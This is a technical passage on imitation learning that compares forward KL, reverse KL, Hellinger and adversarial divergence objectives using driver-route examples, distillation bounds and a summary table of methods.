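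With four demonstrations of the four-legged Ant, cloning scored 82, AIRL 6,024 and FAIRL 6,607. With 32, the scores were 147, 5,984 and 6,365. Both adversarial methods beat cloning on all four robots at every sample size, so the direction of the KL cannot explain the advantage. Ghasemipour and colleagues credit the explicit matching of state frequencies. Training in the simulator, which AIRL and FAIRL do and cloning does not, may also contribute, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra experience. Ghasemipour and colleagues left open whether mode-seeking helps, and said that testing this would need demonstrators with several distinct ways of behaving.

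Ke and colleagues asked which divergence works best for demonstrators of that kind. In their smallest example, an expert chooses actions $a$ and $b$ equally often and never chooses $c$. The learner can always choose $a$, always choose $b$, or use a mixed policy that sometimes chooses $c$. Forward KL selects the mixed policy, because the other two give no probability to something the expert does. Reverse KL selects one of the other two, each with a divergence of log 2, and rules out the mixed policy because it sometimes chooses $c$. On a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre and two routes around it, the best policy under reverse KL took one of the routes, while the best policies under forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence had some chance of entering the centre.

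The same concern arises with continuous actions. If an expert steers left or right around a tree equally often, a normal distribution of fixed width fitted by forward KL is centered on steering straight into the tree. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) reports that researchers often prefer reverse KL for this reason. The problem comes from the family of distributions as much as from the divergence, since a distribution with two peaks could represent both routes under forward KL.

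Ke and colleagues also compared reverse KL with GAIL on six simulated robots. Reverse KL reached higher rewards on three and similar rewards on the rest. This is weak evidence about imitation, because the experts had only one way of moving and the experimenters mixed in some of the true reward to make training converge. *f-GAIL* (2020) made the definition of "closest" depend on the demonstrations by learning the divergence from them, on the grounds that different tasks suit different divergences.

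### Theory since 2025

Recent theory compares a learner trained on a finite sample with the best policy in a family that may not contain the demonstrator. How well the learner can do depends on the distance used. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) measures a learner's error by the Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions, whose square is $\sum_\tau(\sqrt{p(\tau)}-\sqrt{q(\tau)})^2$ and never exceeds 2. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, report its finding that methods based on the usual log loss can exceed the best achievable error by a factor proportional to the length of the task, while algorithms too slow for practical use can achieve a constant factor.

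Maximum likelihood can do badly by this measure. Suppose a driver takes QQ on 99% of trips and MM on 1%, and the family contains only "always QQ" and a coin-tosser. The forward KL is infinite for "always QQ", because that policy never produces MM, and 1.33 nats for the coin-tosser, so maximum likelihood eventually picks the coin-tosser. The squared Hellinger distance is 0.01 for "always QQ" and 0.91 for the coin-tosser, so it favors "always QQ", because the rare MM trips hardly affect it.

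Liu and colleagues analyse reverse KL for distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. With $T$ training episodes, their guarantee has the form

$$D(p_{\hat\pi}\,\|\,p_E)\le C_1\min_{\pi}D(p_\pi\,\|\,p_E)+C_2\,\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{T},$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate students and $1-\delta$ the probability that the bound holds. When the teacher reveals all its action probabilities, the best possible $C_1$ and $C_2$ are both proportional to a number $B$ that measures how unevenly the divergence can fall across a student's trajectories. By contrast, the error of the linear forward-KL fit approaches the best achievable value itself as data accumulate, so its $C_1$ is effectively 1.

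Liu and colleagues also show that common training objectives can fail because they judge every candidate on trajectories that earlier students produced. A bad student may often reach a state where a good student would choose badly, even though the good student would almost never reach that state itself. The good student then looks worse and training keeps the bad one, even in a two-step task with two candidates. Liu and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to states that a candidate would rarely reach. They also find that trajectories from the teacher can support the same guarantee as trajectories from students.

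These results require access to the teacher's probabilities, which a model can provide but a human demonstrator, such as a taxi driver, can't. The teacher must also give enough probability to everything the students do. The forward-KL theory that Liu and colleagues use for comparison instead requires every student to give enough probability to everything the teacher does. Liu and colleagues consider it more natural to place this requirement on the teacher, because a small student may be able to represent only some of the teacher's behaviour.

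Reverse KL also enters when an engineer trains a policy on a reward that is already known. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r]-\beta D(q\,\|\,q_0)=\beta\big[\log Z-D(q\,\|\,p_\beta)\big],\qquad p_\beta\propto q_0\,e^{r/\beta}.$$

Maximising reward with a penalty for leaving the base distribution $q_0$ therefore means finding the policy with the smallest reverse KL to $p_\beta$. In inverse reinforcement learning with neural networks, the reward weights may come from a forward-KL objective, but if the policy network cannot represent the soft-optimal policy, training it on the fitted reward gives a reverse-KL approximation to that policy.

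Dymetman argues that this approximation can concentrate on a few outputs when the reward only marks answers as valid or invalid and $\beta$ is small. In one illustration, the ideal distribution keeps the base model's proportions among three valid answers. A policy that gives valid answers 93% of the time has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the ideal, while one that gives valid answers 98% of the time but mostly repeats one of them has a distance of 0.54. For small enough $\beta$, the repetitive policy scores better on the objective. Forward KL can be used to target the ideal distribution directly, but reverse KL cannot, because it is infinite for any policy with a chance of giving an invalid answer.

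### Choosing what to protect

The methods differ in what happens to the averages when nothing in the family matches the demonstrator.

| Method | Policies searched | Criterion | Feature expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum causal entropy | Soft-optimal for linear rewards | Forward KL of trajectories | Kept |
| Cloning, free | Any, for each state and time step | Forward KL of trajectories | Kept |
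| Cloning, restricted | A chosen policy family | Forward KL of trajectories | Generally lost |
| Boltzmann, ordinary values | One policy per linear reward | Forward KL of trajectories | Generally lost |
| Maximum margin | Optimal for linear rewards | Margin over alternatives | Generally lost |
| Reverse KL | Any restricted family | Reverse KL of trajectories | Generally lost |
| Adversarial | Usually neural networks | Divergence of frequencies | Kept only if all frequencies match |

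Forward KL suits an analyst, such as a planner forecasting traffic, who needs a policy that covers everything the demonstrator does. If the forward KL is 0.05 nats, anything the demonstrator does on 10% of trips has a probability of at least 3.1% under the fitted policy. However, up to 4.9% of the fitted policy's trips can still involve things the demonstrator never does. The log-loss theorem adds a worst-case guarantee for prediction within the feature-matching set.

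Reverse KL suits an engineer whose robot must avoid what the demonstrator never does. If the reverse KL is finite, the policy never does those things, but at 0.05 nats it can still omit up to 4.9% of what the demonstrator does. That is harmless if the omitted trips take one of two equally good routes around a tree, but not if they are the ones where the driver stopped for an ambulance. When the engineer already knows what to prohibit, Ke and colleagues suggest penalising that behaviour separately, without giving up coverage.

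The remaining aim is to perform as well as the demonstrator under every reward that might be the true one. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) adopts it for experts outside the policy class. For rewards in the span whose weight vector has length at most 1, the largest possible difference in expected reward between a policy and the demonstrator is

$$\max_{\|w\|\le1} w\cdot\big(\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\big)=\|\mu_E-\mu(\pi)\|.$$

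Every policy in the feature-matching set reduces this to zero, so the value guarantee alone cannot distinguish the maximum entropy fit to driver A from the lorry driver who never changes roads.

If the family contains no feature-matching policy, the aims can conflict. Suppose a delivery firm must imitate driver A with one fixed route. Forward KL is infinite for every fixed route because driver A uses all four. Reverse KL selects QQ, driver A's most common route, which has 0.6 more quiet stretches than the driver's average. The value criterion selects QM or MQ, which each have one quiet stretch, 0.4 fewer than the average, although driver A takes each of them on one trip in ten.
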